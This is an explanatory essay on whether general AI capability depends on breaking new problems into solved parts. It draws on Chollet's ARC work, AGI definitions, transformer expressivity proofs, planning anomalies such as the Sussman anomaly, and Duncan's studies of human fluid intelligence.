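# Does general AI capability require skill at breaking new problems into solved parts?

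## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle a very wide range of tasks, including ones nobody had prepared it for. "General capability" below means the ability to handle that range of tasks, in people or in machines. Researchers disagree about what it consists of. One long-standing view is that it rests on breaking an unfamiliar problem into smaller problems that one can already solve, and then combining the results. If that is right, progress towards AGI is largely progress in this one skill, and testing it should help to forecast other abilities. Otherwise, a system might be expert at splitting problems yet still handle only a narrow range of tasks, or lose track of what it is doing in any task that takes weeks.

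### Four skills in one task

Suppose a doctor who has run drug trials at home has to organise one in a country she does not know. She has no plan to copy, but much of the work is familiar once she has divided it up. She has read drug regulations before, and can read these with a translator's help. The statistics for deciding how many patients to enrol are the same everywhere. She knows how to train nurses and brief a courier. She doesn't yet know how to get the drug into the country, so she divides that step again, into getting an import licence, hiring a customs agent and finding a cold store near the clinics. Computer scientists call this hierarchical planning, in which the planner breaks abstract steps into smaller ones until it can carry out each of them. The smallest steps are solved subproblems, meaning parts of a task that a person or system can already do reliably when given them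 separately.

Four different skills go into the result, and each can fail while the other three hold.

| Skill | In the trial | A failure of this skill alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: finding a way to split the problem into subproblems | Seeing that the trial needs an import licence, an ethics approval, trained staff and a cold store | Nobody thinks of the import licence, though anyone on the team could have applied for one |
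| Solving the parts | Calculating the number of patients, translating the consent form | The calculation is wrong |
| Composition: combining the results of subproblems into an answer to the whole | Making the drug order, the visit schedule and the number of patients agree | Every document is correct by its own lights, but the order covers 200 patients and the protocol 300 |
| Execution: carrying out the steps of a plan that is already fixed | Running visits, shipments and reports for two years | After eight months one clinic is still using an old version of the protocol |

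In a real project, the four skills affect one another. A clumsy split makes composition harder because it leaves more loose ends between the parts, and a team that discovers a missing licence in month six has to return to decomposition in the middle of execution. A tester therefore can't tell from a failed trial alone which skill was missing, and has to check the parts separately first. Researchers who study language models use this idea to measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of problems a model fails among those whose parts it can all solve. When the gap is large, the parts are not the problem, but the fault could lie in either decomposition or composition. The related term compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts when each part was already in the training data.

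### From subgoals to recombination

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program intended for problems of every kind. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* followed at the end of 1958. The program used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, chose a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not yet be applied, the program set a new goal of making it applicable and worked on that goal in the same way.

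A teaching summary, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces part of a proof in logic. The program has reached "(P or Q) and R" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R". It finds the difference in the left-hand part, makes removing that difference its next goal, applies a rule that swaps the two terms, and stops because the result matches the target. A few lines earlier, it rejects a subgoal for being no easier than one already on its list. This check helps a little to avoid splitting a problem into parts as hard as the original.

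Despite its name, the General Problem Solver worked only on well-defined problems. Somebody had to state the starting point, the goal and the permitted operations in a formal language, and for the trial abroad, writing that statement would be most of the work. A machine can therefore decompose problems and still be narrow. We can't infer from this program whether a machine with a large stock of solved parts would also be narrow, because in the logic proofs the program had only a short list of rules.

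François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, gives the recent version of the claim. (An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.) In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because they had to learn the game, but a chess program's strength may come from its programmers. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and *PotARCin* (2026), a newer test built on ARC, still uses that definition.

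Decomposition is a separate claim about how a system might do this. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that adapting to novelty requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program that fits the task. He thought language models had more than enough functions but had long lacked the ability to recombine them. He expects a modest stock to cover many new problems because of what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. In a talk transcribed by Metacast, he describes a world that looks endlessly new but is made of "the repetition and composition of just a few atoms of meaning". On this account, a large part of intelligence is extracting those atoms from experience and keeping them as abstractions. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* outlines the system he would build on this idea. A neural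 network would extract abstractions from data into a library and suggest promising ones for each new problem. A symbolic search would assemble them into a program, and any new abstractions found along the way would be added to the library.

Chollet's search differs from means-ends analysis in direction. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program worked from the goal down to subgoals, whereas Chollet's search tries combinations of parts until one fits, so how the task divides can be seen only in the finished program. Both split a problem into subproblems, but a test that asks for a plan in advance would miss a system of Chollet's kind. His account also covers where the parts come from, which talk of "splitting into solved parts" leaves out. If the doctor finds that local families expect a village elder to consent before any patient does, she may have no solved part that fits, and would then have to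 learn something new however well she divides the problem.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that general intelligence is a matter of decomposition may mean any of three things, and different findings would count against each. The identity reading is that general capability and decomposition skill are the same thing. The weaker, necessity reading is that a system cannot be general without the skill, though it may need other things too. The sufficiency reading is that a system with the skill and enough solved subproblems to work with will be general.

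The identity reading is the easiest to refute. It would be false if two systems split unfamiliar problems equally well but one could handle a far wider range of tasks, or if two systems had equal breadth but unequal skill at splitting. A supporter who replies that the narrower system in the first case merely lacks solved parts is defending sufficiency, not identity. Chollet does not hold the identity reading. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, pressed him on how much schooling people need, he agreed that building a new program on the fly takes building blocks, and that effective reasoning therefore requires memory. He also doesn't treat success on his own puzzles as proof of generality. In a January 2025 remark quoted by Willison, he said that a system that passes the original ARC has more than zero fluid intelligence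 (the ability to deal with new problems, as opposed to stored knowledge), but that passing reveals little about how much it has.

A system that handled unfamiliar tasks across many fields without decomposing them would count strongly against the necessity reading. Such a system would be hard to identify, because an observer can redescribe nearly any success as decomposition afterward. The doctor's plan, for example, has parts however she arrived at it. Better evidence would come from impairing a system's ability to split problems while leaving its solved parts intact. If its performance on new tasks doesn't drop, that counts against the necessity reading.

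It also matters that the tasks are new. Patel asked why a model that has seen almost everything in training should need to adapt at all, and Chollet conceded that memorisation can automate almost anything so long as the tasks do not change. He replied that tasks do change, and that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so any training set covers only a vanishing share of it. Both points can be true. A system with a vast memory could do a great deal of paid work, but this would not be evidence for or against the necessity reading, because general capability as defined above includes tasks nobody prepared the system for.

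One of Chollet's examples from 2024 suggests how to check for that. The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that language models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. Those models are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. It changes a detail that doesn't affect the difficulty and checks whether the system can still do the task. *PotARCin* applies a similar check to ARC, now that reasoning models have nearly saturated the original puzzles. It tests whether a rule that a system has inferred carries over to closely related uses.

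The sufficiency reading is false if a system can reliably do each part on its own and finds a workable way to split the problem, yet still fails to complete the whole. The failure would then come from combining the parts or from execution. But the phrase "enough solved subproblems" lets a supporter respond to any failure by naming another part the system lacked, even "keeping track of everything else". To prevent this, the tester has to fix the list of parts before the test and show that the system can reliably do each one.

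### Definitions that leave decomposition out

Whether the identity reading is a candidate depends on how intelligence is defined. Two influential definitions do not mention decomposition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed several decades of psychologists' definitions and summarised them in one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately did not list the capacities an agent needs. Reasoning, planning and learning from experience all help, but they treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities and allowed that others, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. A review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), still treats their definition as a serious contender.

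On that definition the identity reading is false, because an agent that reached the same goals by other means would be just as intelligent. The necessity reading becomes an open factual question. Its defenders can draw on an argument from Legg and Hutter, who observed that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence, and concluded that intelligence must involve adapting as quickly as the problem allows. That requirement counts against exhaustive trial, an obvious alternative to splitting a problem up, because exhaustive trial is slow.

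*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the capacities. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists give people, grouped under ten abilities that each count for a tenth of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Decomposition is not on the list. The closest ability is planning, which the paper defines as devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planning is one of five abilities that share the tenth for on-the-spot reasoning.

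By this measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning but none of the ten for storing new long-term memories. Some of the disagreement over decomposition is about how to define AGI. Anyone who accepts the ten-part definition must conclude that a system that decomposes problems perfectly but has no lasting memory would fall well short of AGI, and so must reject the sufficiency reading, unless forming memories counts as one more solved subproblem.

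An article on general intelligence at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the rationalist forum LessWrong, offers a way to separate the verbal dispute from the factual one. It proposes explaining why humans, unlike chimpanzees, master an enormous variety of fields for which evolution gave them no instincts. Any account of the mechanism is a theory about this ability and should not go into the definition. The article gives some indirect support to the decomposition view, which needs a shared stock of parts. If one species is better than another at sailing, smithing and spear-fighting, the three probably share hidden subproblems, such as correcting a movement while making it. But better ways of solving those subproblems, or simply a bigger brain, would produce the same breadth without any improvement in splitting problems.

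### Where the splitting happens

Anyone testing the claim has to specify which system they are testing, because decomposition can happen in four places and success means something different in each.

Decomposition can happen inside a single pass of the model. A language model computes each small piece of its output by running the text so far through a stack of layers, and those layers might find the parts of a problem and combine them without writing out any steps. Patel suggested to Chollet that the middle layers could do a kind of program search. Chollet answered "Possibly. Why not?" and objected only that models able to do this should have solved ARC, which the models of mid-2024 had not done. The necessity reading is hard to refute because a model that answers immediately may still have decomposed the problem in its layers.

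A model can combine old knowledge in new ways in its written reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers (also called chain of thought). Chollet suggested that OpenAI's o3 model does this by searching among possible sequences of written steps, and that the text it settles on is itself the new combination. He presented this as speculation about a system whose workings he could not inspect.

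The decomposition may also come from the harness, the software that runs a model's loop, tools, memory, retries and sub-agents. A harness could divide the trial into twelve jobs, give each to a fresh copy of the model and collect the results. The model and harness together would then decompose the task, even though the model alone may not be able to. Two research groups can therefore report opposite findings about the same AI and both be correct, if one tests the model alone and the other tests it with a harness.

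Finally, a human may have split the problem into parts for the system. A user who writes "list the permits first, then find out who issues each" has already done so. Developers can do the same less visibly. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that in such cases the developers solve the problems and the program stores their solution. He proposes requiring "developer-aware generalization", which means that the system must handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. Without that requirement, a good result may be evidence of human skill at decomposition.

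### Long tasks and coherence

The doctor's trial lasts two years, which raises the question of whether a system that can split a problem also stays on course while it works through the pieces. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, whatever system attempts it. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers confuse this property of a task with context length and long-term memory. Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account in one pass. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

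Task length, context length and long-term memory vary independently. A harness can complete a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, though it may lose a detail that matters later. A system with a very long context has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing. An assistant can remember a customer's preferred airline between sessions without ever having faced a long task.

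Long-horizon coherence is the separate ability to keep actions consistent with one goal and one evolving plan over many steps. Memory helps, but an agent can have access to the original goal and still drift from it. It can also drift while executing every single step faultlessly. For example, if the doctor's clinics have trouble recruiting, they might begin to admit slightly healthier patients. Each admission could be defensible under some reading of the rules, with every form in order, yet by the second year the trial would be testing the drug on people who hardly need it.

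Researchers often summarise performance on long tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly one half. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, which is only a rough measure of the number of dependent steps. A difficult proof may take a mathematician a week but depend on a dozen decisions, while an afternoon of office work can involve hundreds. The time horizon also depends on the harness, the software around the model. Chen and colleagues report, as a recurring finding in the literature, that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A longer time horizon may therefore reflect better decomposition, more solved parts, greater coherence or a better harness around an unchanged model. An experimenter can isolate coherence by giving the system a finished plan made up only of steps it already does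 reliably, and then lengthening the plan.

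## Theoretical arguments for and against the need for decomposition

Some arguments that decomposition is necessary need no experiment, because they start from the limits of any learner that has to fit inside a real brain or computer. The simplest relies on counting. Suppose a puzzle-maker has 50 operations, such as turning a picture upside down or deleting its smallest object, and makes each puzzle by applying six of them in a row. With 50 choices at each step, there are about 16 billion possible chains. A learner that memorised one chain per second would need about 495 years to learn them all. A learner that knew the 50 operations and how to join them could carry out any chain straight away. It would also have nothing new to learn if the puzzle-maker added a seventh step, even though the number of chains would rise to about 781 billion.

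The count assumes that different chains make different tasks. If the operations were "add 1", "add 2" and so on up to "add 50", every six-step chain would add a number between 6 and 300, so the 16 billion chains would amount to only 295 tasks. The first learner could memorise those in five minutes. A learner can also save effort by noticing that whole tasks resemble each other. An estate agent can price any number of new houses from recent sales nearby without splitting the problem into parts. The counting argument therefore shows only that a learner of limited size must compress what it learns. Reusing parts is the natural way to compress if most tasks consist of shared parts, as Chollet proposes in his kaleidoscope hypothesis.

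A solver that knows the operations must still find out which six a puzzle needs. A program that tries a million chains per second could search all the six-step chains in a little over four hours, but the ten-step chains would take about 3,100 years. If the solver knows what the picture should look like after the third of six steps, it can search for each half separately. Each half has 125,000 possible chains, so the two searches together take a quarter of a second. This is a better argument for decomposition than the first count, which concerns only the reuse of parts. But it assumes that the solver is given a correct halfway picture, and finding one can be as hard as solving the puzzle. Liao (2020), in *A Definition of General Problem Solving*, hopes to avoid large-scale search with an algorithm guided by compositionality and general theories about objects.

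### Systematicity and the connectionist reply

An older argument, based on how people understand language, comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist with a phrasebook might know one sentence and not the other, so fluent speakers must be doing something else. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the mind applies the same rules to the same parts wherever they occur.

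Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units. These networks were the forerunners of today's neural networks. A network might learn to handle both sentences, they said, but nothing in its design requires it to. If engineers built in that requirement by giving the network parts and rules, the network would merely be a new kind of hardware for the symbolic system they were defending.

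Connectionists replied that a network can represent structure without storing strings of symbols. Suppose the pair of numbers (1, 0) stands for John and (0, 1) stands for Mary. Adding the two gives (1, 1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution called tensor product representation. The network multiplies each name by a second pair of numbers that stands for its role, lover or beloved, and only then adds the results. "John loves Mary" becomes a two-by-two grid with ones along one diagonal, and "Mary loves John" has its ones along the other. One more multiplication recovers who fills either role. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts are not really present in the sum, so they can't cause the system's behaviour. Other critics replied that symbols don't guarantee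 systematicity either, because a programmer can write a symbolic grammar that accepts one of the two sentences and rejects the other.

Language models now handle both sentences easily, but how far their systematicity extends is an open empirical question. Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about the mind, their argument would support a need for composition more than a need for decomposition, because a person who can understand every combination of familiar parts may still not know which combination would solve her problem.

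### What a transformer can work out in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that divides its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, several parallel channels called heads give every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the problem, so some problems may have too many dependent steps to solve in one pass through the network.

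*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on the ability of a single transformer layer to compose functions, which means using the output of one function as the input to the next. In the paper's example, the prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people, then each mother's profession, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. Answering it takes two lookups, because John's mother has to be identified before her profession can be found.

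The proof compares the layer to three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she has to send her whole list, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits. The layer has the same problem because Faye's part of the prompt can reach the answer only through the heads. *H* heads, each passing on *d* numbers and one total weight at *p* bits apiece, carry *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. If the list takes more bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong. If it takes twice as many, the layer fails on at least one question in six, averaged over random lists.

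A layer in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has roughly 96 heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, a layer of that size can carry 198,144 bits, so the limit would begin to apply at about 14,000 people.

The result depends less on composition than it first appears, since, as Peng and colleagues remark, the proof makes almost no use of Grace's list. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of famous people and ends "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer has to appear at the last token. The layer fails because it must retrieve one entry from a long list and the prompt identifies that entry too late. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the proof from transformers to single layers of state-space models, a rival design.

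Each extra layer helps a transformer follow roughly one more step. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied chains of lookups in which each lookup uses the previous answer. They showed that, for any fixed number of layers *L*, a transformer with *L* layers must become much wider as the prompt grows to follow a chain of *L* lookups. A small model with one more layer can follow the same chain. Unlike earlier limits for multi-layer transformers, this result does not rely on unproved conjectures.

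### How written reasoning lifts the limits

A model that can write before it answers can work through the problem one step at a time. It writes "John's mother is Helen", and its next pass starts with Helen's name in the text, so it only has to find her profession. Chen and colleagues showed that with written reasoning even a one-layer transformer can follow the chains that a small model with *L* layers can't follow without it. Feng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already found a problem in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) that transformers can solve this way but probably can't solve in a single step.

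*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much more transformers can compute as the number of steps they write grows with the length of the input. One of its test cases is the finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and moves among a fixed set of states, as a turnstile moves between locked and unlocked.

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | For 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors | What a transformer can do |
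|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a shallow circuit can do, meaning a circuit of logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input |
| About log *n* | 10 | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Follow any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | 1 million | Decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
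| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for "feasible" |

Results of this kind show that some transformer can solve a problem if it writes enough steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead ask what an already trained transformer can do without its written steps. One of their test problems amounts to following a list of shuffles of five cups and naming the final arrangement. The allowed shuffles can produce only 60 arrangements, so a guess is right one time in 60. A model that writes down the current arrangement after each shuffle can solve a list of any length. They prove that if filler text replaces those notes, accuracy on long enough lists falls to the level of guessing, however the model was trained.

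Small transformers behaved as predicted. Those that learned to write down the cups' arrangement as it changed solved every list from 8 to 128 shuffles, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Transformers trained to answer immediately could track the cups through shorter lists, and those with more layers could handle longer lists before their accuracy collapsed.

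He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The drop shows that these models rely on their written reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the problems require written steps, because nobody knows what a shallow circuit could score on these benchmarks. The models may have been able to answer from shuffled sentences because finished reasoning often states the answer somewhere. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

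### What the proofs leave open about trained models

Merrill and Sabharwal construct weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to show that a transformer can follow any finite-state machine in a linear number of steps. Training might never produce those weights. Their construction also uses a slightly idealised form of attention, and they doubt that the very long reasoning in the last row of the table would be practical.

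The impossibility proofs hold for all possible weights, so they apply to trained models, but often only at absurd sizes. For a two-layer transformer with the heads and precision described above, the bound that Chen and colleagues prove rules out two chained lookups only for prompts of more than 10^1,355 tokens. The difficulty may well start at far shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't establish where. Many of the other results assume that shallow circuits can't simulate every finite-state machine, which complexity theorists believe but haven't proved. The main version of the prediction about the cups also depends on this assumption. In their survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) call connecting such results with the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge.

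These proofs also concern serial computation, in which each step has to wait for the one before, and a task can need a lot of it without being hard to decompose. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that written reasoning should be necessary for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. The cup problem is about as serial as a problem can be, yet splitting it takes no skill, because the list of shuffles is already a list of steps. Dividing up the doctor's drug trial takes a great deal of judgement, but her team can work on many of the parts at the same time. The proofs give good reason to think that a transformer needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, but they don't show that it needs to be good at finding subproblems.

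### A table with every answer in it

A system that stored every answer would not need to decompose problems. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine like this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It stores every sensible conversation that could take place within a set time. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would seem able to discuss anything, although it only looks up replies. If it also stored actions, it could handle every task without decomposing any of them.

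Block's machine refutes the claim that general capability logically requires decomposition, but not the claim that any system people could build would require it, because the machine's table would be too large to build. If a conversation has only ten sensible next words at each point, there are 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Block also thought that the machine would display only the intelligence of the programmers who had filled in the table. The same worry led Chollet to ask for developer-aware generalization.

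A machine that uses time instead of memory is a harder case for supporters. The brute-force puzzle solver needs to store only its 50 operations. A thousand copies, each trying a million chains per second, would finish the six-step puzzles in 16 seconds without subgoals, though the ten-step puzzles would still take three years. Decomposition therefore becomes necessary in practice only above some level of difficulty. Faster computers raise that level, but slowly, because each extra step multiplies the work by 50.

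### Subgoals that get in each other's way

The claim is also doubtful if important problems can't be divided into parts that can be solved separately. The standard example comes from the blocks world, a toy problem for early planning programs, in which a robot arm moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Initially, block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which divides naturally into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". Each is easy to achieve on its own.

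If the arm begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now B has to go on C, but A is on top of B, so the arm must take A off again and undo the first subgoal. If it begins with "B on C" instead, that takes one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three. To free A, the arm must take B off C, which again undoes the subgoal it has just achieved.

The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". A planner that must finish one subgoal before starting the other can't find this solution. If it is allowed to repair subgoals it has broken, it needs at least five moves. The problem became known as the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman discussed it in the 1970s in his work on HACKER, a program that wrote plans and then debugged them.

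Within a few years, planning researchers had written programs that handled the problem well. These programs still split the goal in two, but they left the order of the moves open until a conflict forced a choice, so they could interleave the two plans. A different split also works: a builder who first clears the blocks and then builds from the bottom up can finish each stage before starting the next. The anomaly therefore shows that a correct split can still be a poor one, and that the solved parts may need substantial work before they fit together.

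Some problems can't be split into parts. If each dial of a four-dial lock clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, the thief may need 10,000. This barely weakens the claim that general capability requires decomposition, since no other kind of intelligence would open the second lock any faster. Tasks that people solve all at once are harder to reconcile with the claim. Most people recognise a friend's face without going through any parts they could name. A supporter can say that the brain processes the parts unconsciously. That may be true, but without independent evidence of those parts, it only redescribes recognition as decomposition, and this kind of redescription is what makes the claim so hard to refute.

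### Parts that nobody has yet

A solver may also find that no combination of the available parts is enough. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, compares this to someone who can walk only north, south, east and west, and so can reach any point in a flat field but never a point above it. He argues that people can likewise recombine existing ideas endlessly without reaching certain new ones. He thinks that humans can add a new direction and that neural networks cannot, though they may be very good at recombination. He predicts, for instance, that an AI trained only to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry will not invent hyperbolic geometry, in which a line can have many parallels through the same point.

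Heninger considers the objection that every new idea may be a recombination of old ones at some lower level. Chess programs, for example, have surprised grandmasters with strategies such as pushing the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game. He says they found these by searching through sequences of moves, so what looks like a new strategy is a recombination of old moves. He answers that the lower level is often too big to search, and cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence. A school for deaf children opened in 1977 with 40 pupils and no teacher who could sign. It had 400 pupils by 1983, and by 1986 a visiting linguist found that they had created a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in that time by trying out gestures.

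Blind search does seem unlikely, but the children may have been born with some of the parts, in which case they too were recombining. One of Heninger's examples, hyperbolic geometry, is doubtful for a similar reason. Mathematicians arrived at it by denying one of Euclid's postulates and deducing the consequences, and denial and deduction were both ancient tools. Heninger also argues that each layer of a neural network only combines its inputs, but the same is true of the logic gates in a computer, and nobody takes that as a limit on which ideas a program can express. Current language models can't settle the matter, because they were all trained on text about hyperbolic geometry.

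Even if Heninger is right, new primitives are a problem only for the claim that skill at decomposition is sufficient for general capability. The skill could still be necessary, because an inventor with an entirely new idea usually has to break a problem down to use it.

### One skill or many

"Skill at decomposition" may be thousands of local skills rather than the single skill that people who use the phrase assume. An engineer who is excellent at dividing up a bridge project may be hopeless at planning a court case, because she doesn't know which parts a case has or which of them tend to cause trouble. General advice such as "look for a smaller problem you can solve" is sound in both fields, but on its own it leaves far too many options.

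With the puzzle-maker's numbers, local knowledge could greatly reduce the search. Suppose experience with these puzzles lets a solver rule out 45 of the 50 operations at every step. That leaves 5 choices at each of six steps, or 15,625 chains, a million times fewer than without that experience. This knowledge is useless for puzzles with a different set of operations. If most of the skill at decomposition lies in such knowledge, a system could be very good at breaking down programming tasks and poor at breaking down other problems, and testing it in one field would be a poor way to predict its performance in another.

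The best reply is that a solver must first acquire the local knowledge. When it enters a new field, whatever enables it to work out which operations are worth trying can't be specific to that field. A general skill might therefore be a small part of any single success and still explain why one system picks up new fields faster than another. However, this reply moves the claim closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, with decomposition as just one of the things learned. A language model trained on the writings of every profession might instead hold thousands of local skills and look general for that reason, until it is tested in a field that nobody has written about. Theory can't settle whether a model has a general skill or many local ones, but an experimenter could find out by training a system to decompose problems in one field and then testing it in an unrelated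 one.

### Who formulates the problem

Decomposition starts from a problem that has already been formulated, and in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Roitblat argues that formulating it is the harder part. Anyone who has taken high-school algebra can solve E = mc² for a given mass, but formulating the equation required Einstein to think about mass and energy in a new way. Similarly, computers became good at chess after people recast the game as a search through a tree of moves.

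Roitblat builds on Herbert Simon's 1973 distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, the kind the General Problem Solver needed, comes with the starting point, the permitted moves and the test for success. Many real problems, including what to do about climate change, have none of these until someone chooses a way to frame them. Roitblat calls AI's reliance on people for this work "anthropogenic debt". One of his examples is Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two sets of six drawings and has to say what the first set has in common that the second lacks. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a version of this, but he had changed the task into a choice between two pictures and had first trained the network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence in that system was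 Kharagorgiev's.

Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, from which Roitblat takes the distinction, offers the best reply. An architect designing a house begins with a vague brief and no list of moves. She thinks of one aspect at a time, such as the heating or the floor plan, and each is fairly well structured by the time she works on it. On this account, splitting up a vague problem is a large part of formulating it, so the objection describes the most difficult kind of decomposition.

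This works for the house but less well for what psychologists call insight problems. Roitblat discusses the mutilated checkerboard, an ordinary board of 64 squares with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Dividing the board into regions doesn't help, since dominoes can lie across any boundary, and no partial arrangement shows whether the solver is getting closer. The hard step is thinking to count colours, and the rest is easy. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

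A supporter of decomposition could say that the search for a better representation is itself a subproblem, for instance "find something that is true of every domino". But that subproblem is much easier to state after one knows the answer. Roitblat goes further and claims that AI models can't switch from trying arrangements to looking for a new representation unless their designers built in both strategies. He reports no experiment to support this. To test it, researchers would need insight problems with no published solution, because a language model can repeat the colour argument from its training data.

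## Evidence from human reasoning and from brain injury

Humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, and psychologists have studied what it depends on mostly by comparing people. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others, and he proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributes to every test. The best measures of *g* are tests of fluid intelligence, which use unfamiliar puzzles made of simple shapes so that schooling helps little. If general capability depends on breaking problems into parts, skill at doing so should explain much of the gap between high and low scorers on these tests.

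### Drawing the parts separately

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, has argued that general capability requires skill at breaking new problems into solved parts. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues tested this idea by redesigning matrix problems, a standard type of puzzle for measuring fluid intelligence. A small matrix problem has four boxes in a square, with the last one empty. The solver works out how the first figure differs from the second, then makes the same change to the third figure to fill the empty box.

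Each figure in the redesigned problems has three features. A small circle, for example, has a flag, a tail and a hat. Between the first two boxes, the flag turns black, the tail stays the same and the hat flips over. None of these changes is hard to spot for someone who looks at one feature at a time.

Ordinary matrix problems also strain memory, because the solver has to remember the answers for all three features while choosing among finished figures. Duncan's adult participants drew the answer instead, so they could draw the flag, forget about it and move on to the tail. Those with low fluid intelligence still did poorly, even in an experiment with no time limit. But when the researchers drew the same kind of problem as three small matrices, one for each feature, the low scorers' errors "largely vanished", according to *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O’Brien,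 Mitchell and colleagues, 2022).

This design separates decomposition from the other skills unusually well. Results from the second layout show that the low scorers could solve every part, and drawing the answer made the parts easy to combine, with almost no extra work. Their trouble with the first layout must therefore have come from dividing up the figure or from keeping their attention on one piece of it. This pattern fits the necessity reading, which predicts that people who can solve every part of a new problem will still fail at it if they don't divide it up.

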